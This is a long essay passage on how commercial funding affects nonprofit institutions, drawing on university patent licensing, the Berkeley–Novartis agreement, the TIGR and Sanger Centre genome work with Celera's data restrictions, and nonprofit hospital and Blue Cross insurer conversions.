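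Most university licensing offices earned less than the average, because a few very successful licences pulled it up. Walter Valdivia found in *University Start-Ups* (2013), a Brookings Institution paper, that eight universities took half of all university licensing income in 2012. About 130 universities did not earn enough from licensing to pay for their licensing staff and patent lawyers.

Licensing income differs widely between two public universities. The University of Utah's *The U remains a pathfinder for tech commercialization* reports 531 disclosures and $55.3 million in gross licence income for 2025, or about $104,000 per disclosure. The University of South Alabama had 25 disclosures that year and earned $16,108, or $644 per disclosure. Over six years it earned $121,902 and filed 49 patent applications, or less than $2,500 per application. A lawyer typically charges several times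 that amount for a full application, though some of these were probably cheap provisional filings.

Universities' patent-related income is modest even as a national total. Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn* puts it at $3.6 billion in 2023, while GAO reports that federal agencies committed $42 billion to basic and applied research at universities in fiscal 2023. The same article reports that patent-related income fell by nearly a quarter in 2024. At a 2025 webinar of AUTM, the licensing officers' association, a speaker attributed much of the drop to unusually large gains in the years before.

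Most universities therefore don't depend on licence income the way SDC depended on contracts, and many would save money by closing their licensing offices. They may keep them open as a service to their researchers, or in the hope of one very lucrative licence. That hope is also a commercial incentive, but a much weaker one than having to meet a payroll.

### Secrecy, publication and choice of topic

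Eric Campbell and his colleagues tested Cottrell's worry about secrecy in a survey published in 2002. According to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists replied. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for data or materials behind a published result, 47% had been refused at least once in the previous three years. Scientists turned down only about one request in ten, but 28% of the geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published work.

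Campbell and Bendavid report that only 12% of geneticists admitted to refusing a request. Those who had withheld something cited effort and publication more often than money: 80% said it would have taken too much effort to produce, 64% were protecting a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% were protecting their own. However, scientists who had patented their work or started companies were more likely to refuse requests and to delay publication. This may be partly because successful scientists probably receive more requests as well as more patents.

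Contracts with companies also caused delays. More than 80% of life-science companies that funded university research said their agreements sometimes required secrecy until someone had filed for a patent. Almost all of the licensing directors thought academics should share freely after publication, but fewer than a third thought they should do so before publication.

Azoulay and colleagues tracked what 3,862 academic life scientists published between 1968 and 1999, 473 of whom had patented something. The scientists who patented were already more productive and tended to patent just after a good year, so a simple comparison would mislead. To adjust for this, the researchers used past publications, field, employer and similar facts to estimate how likely each scientist was to patent in a given year, and gave more weight to scientists whose choice was unlikely. A prolific biochemist who never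 patented therefore counts for more, as does an obscure one who did. The method can't correct for differences that the data do not record, such as ambition.

After this adjustment, patenting was associated with more publications. Azoulay, Ding and Stuart found no effect on the quality of those publications in their 2006 working paper, but a weak positive one in the version published in 2009. They suggest that the two activities help each other because companies prefer to license from scientists with strong reputations, which scientists build by publishing. American law also allows an inventor to apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, though publishing first can forfeit patents abroad.

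Scientists' choice of topics did change after they patented. They wrote more often with company researchers, published more in journals that company researchers used, and gave their papers titles worded more like those of colleagues who held patents. Azoulay and colleagues call this shift moderate and decline to say whether it was harmful, because a commercially useful question can also be scientifically important. It is still the best evidence in these studies of something like commercial drift. The shift required no change to a university's charter or budget, and a university that counted only its publications would have seen an improvement.

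Other researchers have asked whether university ownership brings more inventions into use. Norwegian professors owned their inventions outright until 2003, when a reform gave most of the rights to the universities and left the inventor with about a third of the income. In *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (2018), Hans Hvide and Benjamin Jones used national records of workers, firms and patents to compare university researchers with other Norwegians before and after the change. The rates at which university researchers started companies and filed patents fell by about half, and the quality of the companies and patents declined.

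Norway's licensing offices were new, and experienced ones might have done better. The reform also took rights from professors, while Bayh-Dole took them mainly from the federal government, so the Norwegian result does not show that the American law reduced invention. But it does suggest that universities can discourage their researchers by claiming a large share of the income from their work.

### When the sponsor has a product to sell

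The evidence of harm is stronger for drug trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies.

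The sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks for bias, and they were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias the standard checks do not detect. A sponsor can, for example, compare its drug with a weak alternative. Alternatively, companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect success. This would produce favourable results without any distortion, but it would not explain why the conclusions so often went beyond the results. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to support a conclusion.

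The review shows the risk when the organisation paying for a study will profit from a particular answer. It does not measure what happens when a university accepts industry money, because many of these trials took place inside companies.

### Berkeley and Novartis

In April 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, held an auction for a corporate partner in plant genetics (Eaton, *Novartis*, Stanford business-school case, 2004). According to a paper in the National Research Council's *Research Teams and Partnerships* (1999), research money was short and the university was concerned about the lead that four or five huge international companies had in agricultural genetics. Novartis, a Swiss drug and agriculture company, won.

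Novartis promised $25 million over five years to the department of plant and microbial biology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight*, the company got first rights to license 30% to 40% of the department's discoveries, while the university kept the patents and would collect royalties. Novartis had 90 days to negotiate exclusively for those discoveries, and the department could not publish them until that period ended. All but two members of the department signed the agreement, according to Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go*. Novartis also held two of the five seats on the committee that decided how to spend the money, as Eyal Press and Jennifer Washburn reported in *The Kept University* (2000).

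In return, researchers could use the company's private databases of plant genes. Nobody had consulted the graduate students, whose work Novartis could now review before publication. Kreeger describes lasting anger about this in *University Bargains with Students' Rights*, though many students also said the company had not interfered with or delayed their work.

The agreement ended in November 2003. Novartis had spun off its agricultural business as a new company, Syngenta, which wanted to focus on turning existing discoveries into products and chose not to renew. Dalton (2003), in *Syngenta ends plant-research deal with Berkeley*, reported that the company had reviewed about 375 research abstracts and held early talks about licensing only one discovery. A Berkeley official said the money had paid for exploratory research that would not otherwise have happened.

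Berkeley's academic senate, which represents the faculty, had meanwhile commissioned a $225,000 outside review from a team at Michigan State University. GMWatch's *Berkeley-Novartis deal gets thumbs down from peer reviewers* (2004), a campaign site's copy of a Chronicle of Higher Education story, gives the main findings. The reviewers called the agreement an intriguing experiment but saw little reason to repeat it. They also found that it had affected the tenure case of Ignacio Chapela, a faculty member who had criticised the deal. Berkeley had refused him tenure in late 2003.

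The reviewers took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure. His best-known paper, on modified genes in Mexican maize, had drawn heavy scientific criticism, so Berkeley may have had other grounds for denying it. But the final committee included someone closely involved in the Novartis contract. GMWatch's *Biotech deal still clouds tenure* (2005) reports that a new chancellor, facing a possible lawsuit, appointed a fresh committee and accepted its recommendation to grant tenure. The department had doubled its graduate programme with Novartis's money, while fewer undergraduates chose to study there.

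So the deal more clearly harmed the university's treatment of a critic than its research. The contract limited how long the company could delay a paper and did not let it block one. Berkeley also had other funders, so it could let the agreement lapse without closing the department. Tenured professors could criticise the company without risking their jobs, but Chapela did not yet have tenure, and the students had no such protection. One department can't show how much each of these safeguards mattered. In drug trials, where a company may run the whole study, researchers often have none of these safeguards, and the signs of bias are much clearer.

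### The government asks for a share

In September 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that taxpayers should get half the profit from university patents that result from federal research. He compared the government to an investor who had paid for an entire business (Zhang 2025, *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents*). His department then published funding terms that might require recipients to share their revenue with it.

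A month earlier, Lutnick had written to Harvard University, accusing it of breaking Bayh-Dole's rules and threatening to take over its patents or license them to others. The administration was in a much wider fight with Harvard at the time, so the letter is weak evidence of a new interest in licensing rules. In February 2026, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights.

The plan would raise much less than Lutnick implied when he suggested it would help pay for Social Security, the federal pension system. IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick’s Royalty Grab* (2026) estimates the maximum at $1.8 billion a year, half of universities' patent income in 2023. Half of the lower 2024 figure is about $1.35 billion, less than Social Security spends in half a day.

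The effect on universities also depends on whether the government would take half of an office's gross income or half of its profit. The average office in Campbell and Bendavid's survey had $2.3 million left after paying its inventors and its own costs, and half of that would leave the university about $1.1 million. If the government instead took half of the $5.8 million gross and the inventors kept their 40%, the office would lose about $600,000 a year. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *A University Patent Royalty Tax Would Sabotage America’s Innovation Engine* (2025) objects that most offices already run at a loss. Valdivia's figures are consistent with that, but those offices would owe nothing under a levy on profit alone.

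*Taxing University Royalties Would Deliver Few Benefits but Great Harms* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours strong patent rights, credits university licensing with 19,000 start-ups between 1996 and 2020 and with hundreds of new drugs. These totals don't show how many of the companies and drugs would have appeared anyway. Some critics of Bayh-Dole want universities to earn less from patents because, they argue, exclusive licences keep other scientists from using new basic knowledge. Zhang cites a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that made this argument and called for universities to make their discoveries freely available. Giving the government a share of the royalties would not give other scientists access to those discoveries.

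It would also give the government a financial stake in its decisions on march-in requests. An agency considering such a request now has no stake in the licence, which makes it one of the few outside parties able to overrule a university's commercial decision. An agency entitled to half the royalties on a drug would lose money by forcing down the drug's price. Agencies have refused every march-in request even without that incentive.

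By October 2026 some people were proposing that the government run federally funded research like a venture fund. Joseph Allen, who helped to pass the Bayh-Dole Act as a Senate aide, called this a profoundly bad idea in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (2026). He is not a neutral observer, but the studies of patenting give some grounds for concern about the proposal. Azoulay and colleagues found a moderate shift towards commercial topics among scientists whose funders mostly had no share in the profits. A funder that shared in the profits would have its own reason to favour those topics when choosing projects.

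## Genome research: TIGR and the Sanger Centre

A start-up called Human Genome Sciences (HGS) bought the commercial rights to everything that The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR), a nonprofit in Maryland, would discover. This was six years before Novartis bought first rights to about a third of one Berkeley department's discoveries. TIGR sequenced DNA, which means working out the order of its chemical letters. The Sanger Centre, near Cambridge in England, did similar work in the same decade with money from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The Centre gave its results away, often before it had finished checking them.

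### A funder with rights to everything

In 1991 Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked for the NIH, announced that they had sequenced fragments of hundreds of genes active in the human brain. The NIH applied for patents on them, although nobody knew what most of the genes did. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the patent office rejected the applications in 1992 and the NIH dropped them two years later. By then an investor, Wallace Steinberg, had persuaded both men to leave and run TIGR.

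HGS promised TIGR $70 million over ten years, starting in September 1992, and raised the sum to $85 million the following year. In return, Bishopp reported in the trade newsletter BioWorld, HGS received exclusive worldwide rights to TIGR's work, including work funded by others. Where charities or government agencies did not let TIGR sign over inventions made with their grants, HGS got a licence that was exclusive as far as the law allowed.

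In May 1993 HGS resold some of what it had bought, announcing a $125 million deal with the drug company SmithKline Beecham. SmithKline got exclusive worldwide rights to the drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests that came out of the collaboration, according to the Pink Sheet. BioWorld reported that SmithKline paid $37 million for 7% of HGS's shares and, by the second agreed milestone, another $63 million in fees and other payments. The $100 million total was more than HGS had promised TIGR for ten years of research, though HGS also did its own sequencing.

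HGS, TIGR and SmithKline agreed to open a database of human gene data to outside scientists for research use, with conditions to protect their own rights. HGS's head of business development told BioWorld that he could not disclose how the companies would protect the data. Britain's Medical Research Council signed an agreement with all three to get access, according to BioCentury's *Human Genome Sciences deal* (1995). Scientists who collaborated with TIGR could face stricter terms, under which HGS could read their manuscripts in advance, delay them and delete passages.

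### What TIGR gave up in 1997

TIGR published its best-known work despite these restrictions. In July 1995, with HGS's support, it published the complete sequence of the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, the first for any free-living organism. BioWorld reported that HGS took the data to another company, MedImmune, to develop vaccines, while Venter made the whole sequence public. Two months later, TIGR described fragments of some 30,000 human genes in *Nature*.

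The two sides parted in June 1997, halfway through the contract. BioCentury's *Happy with their divorce* (1997) treated the split as an example of academic and industrial goals interfering with each other, and quoted HGS's chief executive, William Haseltine, calling the alliance "of decreasing value over time". Neither side said much in public about its grievances. The agreement they signed (Human Genome Sciences and TIGR, 1997) forbade them to criticise each other, so the friendly quotations in their press release are poor evidence of how they had got on.

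Under the terms, TIGR gave up more than $38 million that HGS would have paid over the next five and a half years, and HGS kept the patents on everything TIGR had done so far. For two years TIGR also had to share the proceeds of any new commercial deal involving human proteins that might serve as drugs.

TIGR also agreed not to compete with HGS for four years. The press release, TIGR (1997), described this as a promise not to make commercial agreements on certain proteins that HGS was developing. But the contract also barred the nonprofit from seeking or accepting government or charitable grants aimed at those proteins, and from doing any research on their sequencing or medical effects, unless it had already started. HGS chose the proteins, up to a fixed number, and TIGR had to keep their names secret.

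In exchange, HGS gave TIGR and its non-commercial partners a licence to use the earlier discoveries for research, and lifted nearly all the limits on publication. TIGR released 40 million letters of microbial DNA on the day of the announcement, according to Human Genome News (1998).

A letter attached to the agreement shows how much influence HGS had over TIGR. HGS was trying to buy laboratory equipment that TIGR leased, and TIGR had stopped paying the leasing company after February to help HGS bargain over the price. When the company threatened legal action, TIGR still did not pay because HGS had asked it not to. HGS promised to cover any costs.

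By this point HGS had captured TIGR. TIGR paid a high price to regain its independence, but HGS also wanted to leave. HGS's president told investors that the split would free over $38 million for the company to develop its own drugs. The split is therefore weaker evidence that TIGR resisted commercial pressure than it would be if HGS had wanted to keep funding it.

### How the Sanger Centre got its money

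The Sanger Centre's history also began with a commercial offer. In the early 1990s John Sulston in Cambridge and Robert Waterston in St Louis were working together to sequence the DNA of a tiny worm when an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, asked them to join a private effort to sequence the human genome. James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome programme, warned the Medical Research Council that it might lose Sulston. Morgan, who managed the Wellcome Trust's part in the project, recalls in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that the council turned to the Trust.

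The Trust had recently refused to pay for sequencing the worm's genome because it saw no clear medical use. In 1992 it agreed to pay for human sequencing, and it set up its own research station for the first time, in a former engineering laboratory. The Trust's income came from an endowment, so it did not need to earn anything from the sequence.

### The Bermuda principles

In February 1996 the Trust gathered about 50 scientists and officials in Bermuda to plan the next stage of the Human Genome Project, the international public effort. Sulston and Waterston proposed the release rule they already used for the worm. Laboratories sequence DNA in short overlapping pieces, which software joins into longer stretches. Under the Bermuda principles, large laboratories would automatically post every stretch of more than 1,000 letters on their websites, preferably each day, and send finished sequence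 to the public databases at once. Until then, American funders had allowed laboratories six months to release their data.

The rule let laboratories see what others were working on, avoid repeating it and catch each other's mistakes. It also removed two things that a laboratory could otherwise have sold, early access to the data and a patent on the bare sequence. Nobody pays for a subscription to data that is already free. An invention must be new and not obvious to earn a patent, and an examiner can count a sequence on a public website against anyone who claims it later. A scientist who later discovered what a gene did could still patent a use for it, and several people at the meeting hoped that open data would encourage such patents.

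Posting the human sequence is also irreversible, so a later director of the Sanger Centre who wanted to sell it would have had little left to sell. A promise in a charter gives less protection because trustees can reinterpret it, as the osteopathic college's trustees tried to do.

The Trust made the rule a condition of its grants for human sequencing, and the NIH did the same in April 1996. The Bayh-Dole Act prevented the NIH from simply forbidding patents, so it discouraged them and said it would watch for them. Laboratories that refused to share also risked losing their place in the project. Even so, Maxson Jones and colleagues found that practice lagged behind the rule. The Sanger Centre itself was posting data weekly a month before the meeting, and in 1997 some laboratories released theirs only every three months.

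Some scientists disliked the rule for reasons unrelated to money. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data and did not want to patent sequences, boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machines were working properly. Venter and Adams made a similar case in *Science* against imposing nightly release on everyone. HGS was still funding them, which is a reason to discount their view but not Olson's.

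Corporate money sometimes supported open data. In 1994 the drug company Merck announced that it would fund Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments of human genes and publish them within 48 hours. Merck feared that broad patents held by HGS and its rivals would hinder its own research. It made its money from drugs, so free gene data lowered its costs, whereas HGS's business depended on owning the genes.

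### What restricted data cost

In May 1998 Venter announced a new company, later named Celera, to sequence most of the human genome in three years for $300 million. It planned to use some of the public project's results as well as its own, according to *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (Human Genome News, 1998). Celera published a draft in 2001, and until 2003 it controlled the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced.

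Academic scientists could look at Celera's data for free if they agreed not to pass it on or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to turn the data into a product had to negotiate a licence. The buyers knew all the data would be free by 2003, but Venter said they did not want to wait.

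These arrangements made it possible to measure how such restrictions affect later research. *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with 2,851 genes that entered the public databases that year. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 scientific papers each, compared with 2.1 for the public genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public genes.

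Part of that gap arose because the public project had targeted some medically important genes first, leaving Celera with genes that were on average less promising. Williams adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001. She also found that research on a gene increased once it became public. Overall, she estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

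Her most convincing test uses only Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which year it was resequenced. The genes that stayed restricted for the extra year fell behind in known links to diseases and other traits and had not caught up by the end of the decade. Some scientists may have moved to other genes instead of doing less work, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller.

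### Why patents seemed to do less harm

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015), a later study, found that gene patents had almost no effect on subsequent research. It matched the DNA sequences in American patent applications to individual genes. Patented genes had attracted more research than unpatented ones even before they were patented, so the study compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, which scientists had studied about equally beforehand. A second method relied on some patent examiners being more lenient than others and on applicants being assigned an examiner more or less at random. Neither method showed an important effect on scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests, though the second gave less precise results.

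The two studies looked at different kinds of control. Anyone can read a gene's sequence in a published patent application, whether or not the patent is granted, and owners of human gene patents have rarely gone to court. Celera's users had to accept a contract before they could see the data. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. The most likely explanation is that restricting access did more of the damage than ownership itself.

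If that is right, the limits on TIGR's data and publications may have done more harm than HGS's patents, though neither study examined TIGR. Refusing patents could also backfire, because a company that cannot patent a discovery has more reason to keep it secret or restrict access by contract. Celera, for example, relied on contracts after the patent office turned down most of its gene applications.

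### Whether the race was worth it

Celera's defenders can reply that the public project would have been slower without a competitor. Smaglik raised this possibility in 1998 in *Private Genome Sequencing Effort May Hasten Separate Public Venture*. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 and added an early draft. Williams's estimates don't include this possible effect because they take Celera's existence as given.

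If 1,047 genes stayed restricted for one year and 635 for two, the total delay was 2,317 gene-years, or roughly one month on average for each of the 27,882 genes in her data. This estimate treats all genes as equally important and counts each restricted year as a full year of lost research, which is consistent with her results but not proven by them. Some genes were public before Celera existed, so to make up for the loss, the race would have had to make the rest public somewhat more than a month earlier on average.

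Competition from Celera probably did speed up the public project. But Sulston and Waterston had argued well before Celera was founded that the project could finish before 2005, so Celera cannot take credit for the full two years. The benefit of competition also does not justify Celera's restrictions. Williams suggests that a government or charity could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its genes, which would have rewarded the company without the delay those restrictions caused.

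### Funder, founder and release rule

TIGR and the Sanger Centre differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of funding. Sulston was a socialist who had made immediate release an absolute rule by late 1994, before the Bermuda meeting. He and Watson had wanted Wellcome's money partly to keep the human genome in the public domain, so his views helped determine who funded him. The NIH had also tried to patent Venter's fragments before HGS paid for anything, which shows that a government agency could be just as interested in owning genes as a company.

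TIGR released a large store of microbial data on the day HGS's restrictions ended, with Venter still in charge. A year later he helped start Celera. Its investors needed revenue from data, and it restricted access again. Waterston's laboratory released its results quickly with both NIH and Merck money. In these examples of the same scientists working under different funders, the funder's terms predict what happened to the data better than whether the funder was a company. However, scientists also choose their funders, as Venter did with Celera.

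The Sanger Centre also never had to keep its rule while short of money. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH together paid for 90% of the public project's human sequencing. If the Trust had refused to fund Sulston in 1992, as it had refused to fund his worm project, Bourke's offer would have been much harder to turn down.

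## Nonprofit hospitals and health insurers

Hospitals allow a much broader test than a pair of genome laboratories. *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (Herpfer, Lin and Maturana, 2024) followed 5,064 American hospitals that were nonprofit in the early 1990s, counting government hospitals as nonprofits, and found that 509 of them later became for-profit. Fewer nonprofit health insurers converted, but the sums involved were much larger. In two cases, Blue Cross of California and CareFirst in Maryland, regulators had the power to refuse the conversion.

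### Why they converted

Most of the hospitals that converted were short of money. Commonwealth Fund's *A Statistical Analysis of the Impact of Nonprofit Hospital Conversions* (2001) describes two waves of conversions. The first ran from 1983 to 1985, after Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, changed how it paid hospitals, and the second came in the mid-1990s. Sloan's *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (2002) reviews case studies of sixteen hospitals that changed owners. All but one reported financial trouble, present or expected, and nearly all said they could not compete for insurers' contracts. A chain that buys a nonprofit hospital can sell shares to pay for new buildings, which the hospital could not do on its own. The trustees usually started the conversion, and the hospital would often have closed otherwise.

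Conversion may also help remove poor managers. Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios found that buyers acquired financially weak nonprofit hospitals half as often as financially weak for-profit ones, partly because nonprofits had weaker oversight.

Doctors and hospitals founded the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurance plans during the 1930s. According to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*, the early plans accepted anyone, sick or healthy, and charged everyone in an area the same premium. In return they got tax breaks and favourable regulation. Commercial insurers later attracted the healthiest customers with lower prices, and the Blues began to compete for those customers. In 1994 their national association began letting for-profit companies own member plans. Many plans then merged, sold themselves or converted to for-profit status, usually arguing that they needed capital to keep up with bigger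 rivals.

### Valuation, review and payment

CareFirst's plan shows how a conversion works. The nonprofit would become a company with shares and issue all of them to charitable foundations. WellPoint would immediately buy those shares, acquiring the business and leaving the foundations with cash for the public's benefit. State regulators first had to decide whether the price was fair and whether the deal served the public.

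To check the price against fair market value, Maryland's insurance regulator hired the investment firm Blackstone, which valued CareFirst in four ways:

- the share prices of similar insurers, plus 20% to 30% for control of the company
- the prices buyers had paid for similar insurers
- CareFirst's expected future cash, discounted to its present value
- that same cash value plus half of the gains WellPoint expected from the merger

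In August 2002 these methods produced estimates ranging from $1.35 billion to $2.25 billion. Six months later, after insurers' shares had fallen, Blackstone settled on a range of $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion.

Trustees may often have sold nonprofit hospitals for too little. Sloan cites a study he co-authored in which buyers who converted hospitals to for-profit status earned average returns well above their cost of capital. An earlier study of North and South Carolina found returns closer to that cost. Neither study could fully account for promises, such as continued charity care, that buyers made in place of cash.

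About half the states have passed laws specifically on health-care conversions, many of them in the late 1990s. Herpfer and colleagues counted three kinds of veto: approval by the attorney general, approval by another state agency, and a "certificate of need", a permit that some states require for major health-care investments or changes of ownership. Hospitals converted less often in states with more of these vetoes. The researchers found that weaker rules, such as advance notice to the attorney general, non-binding recommendations, public hearings and monitoring after the sale, had no noticeable effect on how many hospitals converted. A hearing might still improve the price or terms.

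### Blue Cross of California

In 1993, while still a nonprofit, Blue Cross of California moved much of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public. The company profile *WellPoint Health Networks Inc* puts the proceeds at $517 million. When a nonprofit converted, its full value normally went to charity, but Blue Cross had not yet converted and only its subsidiary had investors.

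According to Governing, WellPoint offered $100 million in charitable donations. The conversion needed approval from Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, who rejected the offer as too low. The dispute lasted most of his three years in office. WellPoint made things worse for itself by telling a leading legislator, who had written a bill to make nonprofit directors more accountable, that he did not understand the market. It also annoyed the governor by hesitating to join an insurance pool he was promoting. Across the country, Consumers Union and other advocacy groups were attacking such deals as corporate greed.

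*WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (Los Angeles Times, February 1996) reported that regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. *Governing* puts the final value at $3.2 billion, 32 times the first offer. WellPoint's lawyer said the charities had gained from the company's good performance. That is partly true, since investors' enthusiasm for WellPoint had raised the value of the stake, but the stake belonged to a charity. Despite the payment, WellPoint became the country's fourth-largest health insurer, and its share price tripled. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring later cited the case as a precedent.

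The money went to two new conversion foundations. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the California HealthCare Foundation started with $2.1 billion and the California Endowment with $900 million. Within a few years they had given more than $600 million to clinics and other health-care providers.

Other states did much worse. Nevada's regulators let the Colorado plan take over the state's Blue Cross plan without valuing it first, and Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Virginia got $175 million and used it to pay off state debt. Missouri let its St Louis plan move about 80% of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, then realised its mistake and fought in court to recover shares later worth about $400 million. The legal principle was much the same everywhere, but the sums depended heavily on whether an official with power over the deal used it early enough.

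### CareFirst

CareFirst was profitable, making $104 million in 2002 on revenue of $6.7 billion, and had 3.24 million members, according to Maryland General Assembly's *Session Laws, 2003* (2003). In January 2002 it asked to convert to for-profit status and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, which WellPoint later raised to $1.37 billion. Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, heard over 100 hours of testimony and rejected the proposal in March 2003. In his report (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003), he was unusually frank about how the deal came about.

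CareFirst's consultants had told the board that the insurer needed to grow by merging, and its bankers had said it could not stay as it was. Blackstone found that CareFirst could fund its capital needs and had more cash available than the consultants had estimated. The board nevertheless ruled out Highmark, another Blue Cross insurer, because Highmark was not for-profit. That left WellPoint and Trigon, a Virginia insurer that CareFirst's advisers had long considered the better fit.

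CareFirst wanted the buyer to pay CareFirst's executives large bonuses for completing the merger. Both bidders objected, but WellPoint eventually agreed to a modified version. Larsen concluded that this agreement played a significant part in WellPoint's win. CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, had told the board that a sale to Trigon would cost 2,000 jobs, a figure his staff's analysis did not support. He also wanted to run the combined company, although Trigon would have been the buyer. A lawyer who had once negotiated Jews's employment contract took part in the talks with Trigon, and the board's chairman did not know how large the lawyer's role was.

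In January 2003 the parties replaced the merger bonuses with "retention" bonuses. William Jews, CareFirst's chief executive, would have received his even if WellPoint did not keep him on. Maryland law let executives receive payment from a conversion only for continued work, so the bonuses alone were enough to block the deal.

The price was another ground for refusal. The two bids ended in a tie, and Larsen found that Trigon would have paid more if asked. CareFirst was relying on the regulator to set a fair price. WellPoint's offer was at least $80 million below the bottom of Blackstone's range, and Larsen thought a proper auction might have brought a price above the top of it.

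His objection about the company's purpose would have stood even at a higher price. In a statement quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003), he said that the board "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company". He found no evidence that the directors had asked how either buyer's prices or rules on whom to insure would affect subscribers.

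CareFirst had drifted from its nonprofit mission well before its proposed sale to WellPoint. California Healthline's *Maryland Lawmakers to ‘Thwart’ Sale of Carefirst to WellPoint* reported that it had pulled out of Medicare's managed-care programme and then out of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so that 40,000 patients had to change plans. It had also asked to raise premiums on policies that required no health check by 47% one year and 50% the next, and the commissioner's office had refused both times. Maryland blocked the sale and WellPoint did not appeal, but this could not by itself reverse the earlier changes. The legislature therefore also gave the state authority to replace many of the directors, as American Medical News (2004) reported, and banned a conversion for five years.

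Some Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans have since restructured without converting. In 2023 North Carolina's legislature let the state's plan move assets into a parent company under the same executives. Healthcare Dive reported concerns that the nonprofit could now move money without proper oversight.

### Did more patients die?

In the late 1990s, regulators deciding on hospital conversions had little evidence about what happened to patients afterwards. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) linked a survey of older Americans to records of 73,503 hospital admissions between 1984 and 1995. Of the 3,645 hospitals, 133 had become for-profit. The study compared each converted hospital with its own record five or more years before conversion, and adjusted for patients' age, disabilities and diagnoses.

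Before the hospitals converted to for-profit ownership, about 25% of patients died within a year of admission. For patients admitted one to two years after a conversion, the risk was 9 percentage points higher. In the main analysis, this increase disappeared by the third year, but a 5-point increase remained under a second method that compared hospitals within the same area. Staffing was lowest in the two years when mortality was highest, and profit margins ended 6 points higher than they started. Deaths did not rise similarly at hospitals that went from for-profit to nonprofit or government ownership, so the disruption of changing owners probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

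The estimate is imprecise. Only about 200 of the admissions took place one to two years after a conversion, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 17 points.

Sloan used a different set of hospital records, from 1988 to 1996, and found no change in deaths in hospital, though pneumonia complications became more common. This is compatible with the results of Picone and colleagues, who found no clear rise in deaths within a month either. They suggested this was because relatives notice when a patient dies on the ward, but seldom connect a death eight months later with a missing test or poor discharge planning. A hospital that wants to save money can therefore cut the care that nobody can check, which is an example of what Hansmann called contract failure.

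Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published the largest of these patient studies in the medical journal JAMA in 2014, comparing 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 that did not. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* explains that they matched the two groups on size, teaching status and local market, then compared how each changed over time. Profit margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and 0.4% at the others. Mortality, the quality of care and the share of poor or minority patients did not change noticeably. Jha told the Harvard Gazette that anyone trying to improve hospital care should regard for-profit status as a distraction.

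The JAMA team looked at the two years after conversion, the same period in which Picone and colleagues had found more deaths, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement. Chance might explain it, given those 200 admissions, whereas the JAMA study covered more than 1.8 million patients at the converting hospitals alone. Hospitals may also have become more careful, because by the 2000s the government was publishing comparisons of their quality. The JAMA result deserves more weight on mortality among older patients, but the study covered only Medicare patients, and the researchers had no reliable measure of charity care.

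### Separating cause from selection

Struggling hospitals are more likely to convert, and they might have cut services or recovered their profits even if they had not converted. Herpfer and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using the state vetoes. If two struggling hospitals are in different states, and only one state lets its attorney general refuse a conversion, the hospital in the other state is more likely to convert, for a reason unrelated to its patients or finances. The researchers used the number of vetoes in each state to predict how likely a hospital was to be for-profit, then tested whether hospitals with a higher predicted likelihood behaved differently.

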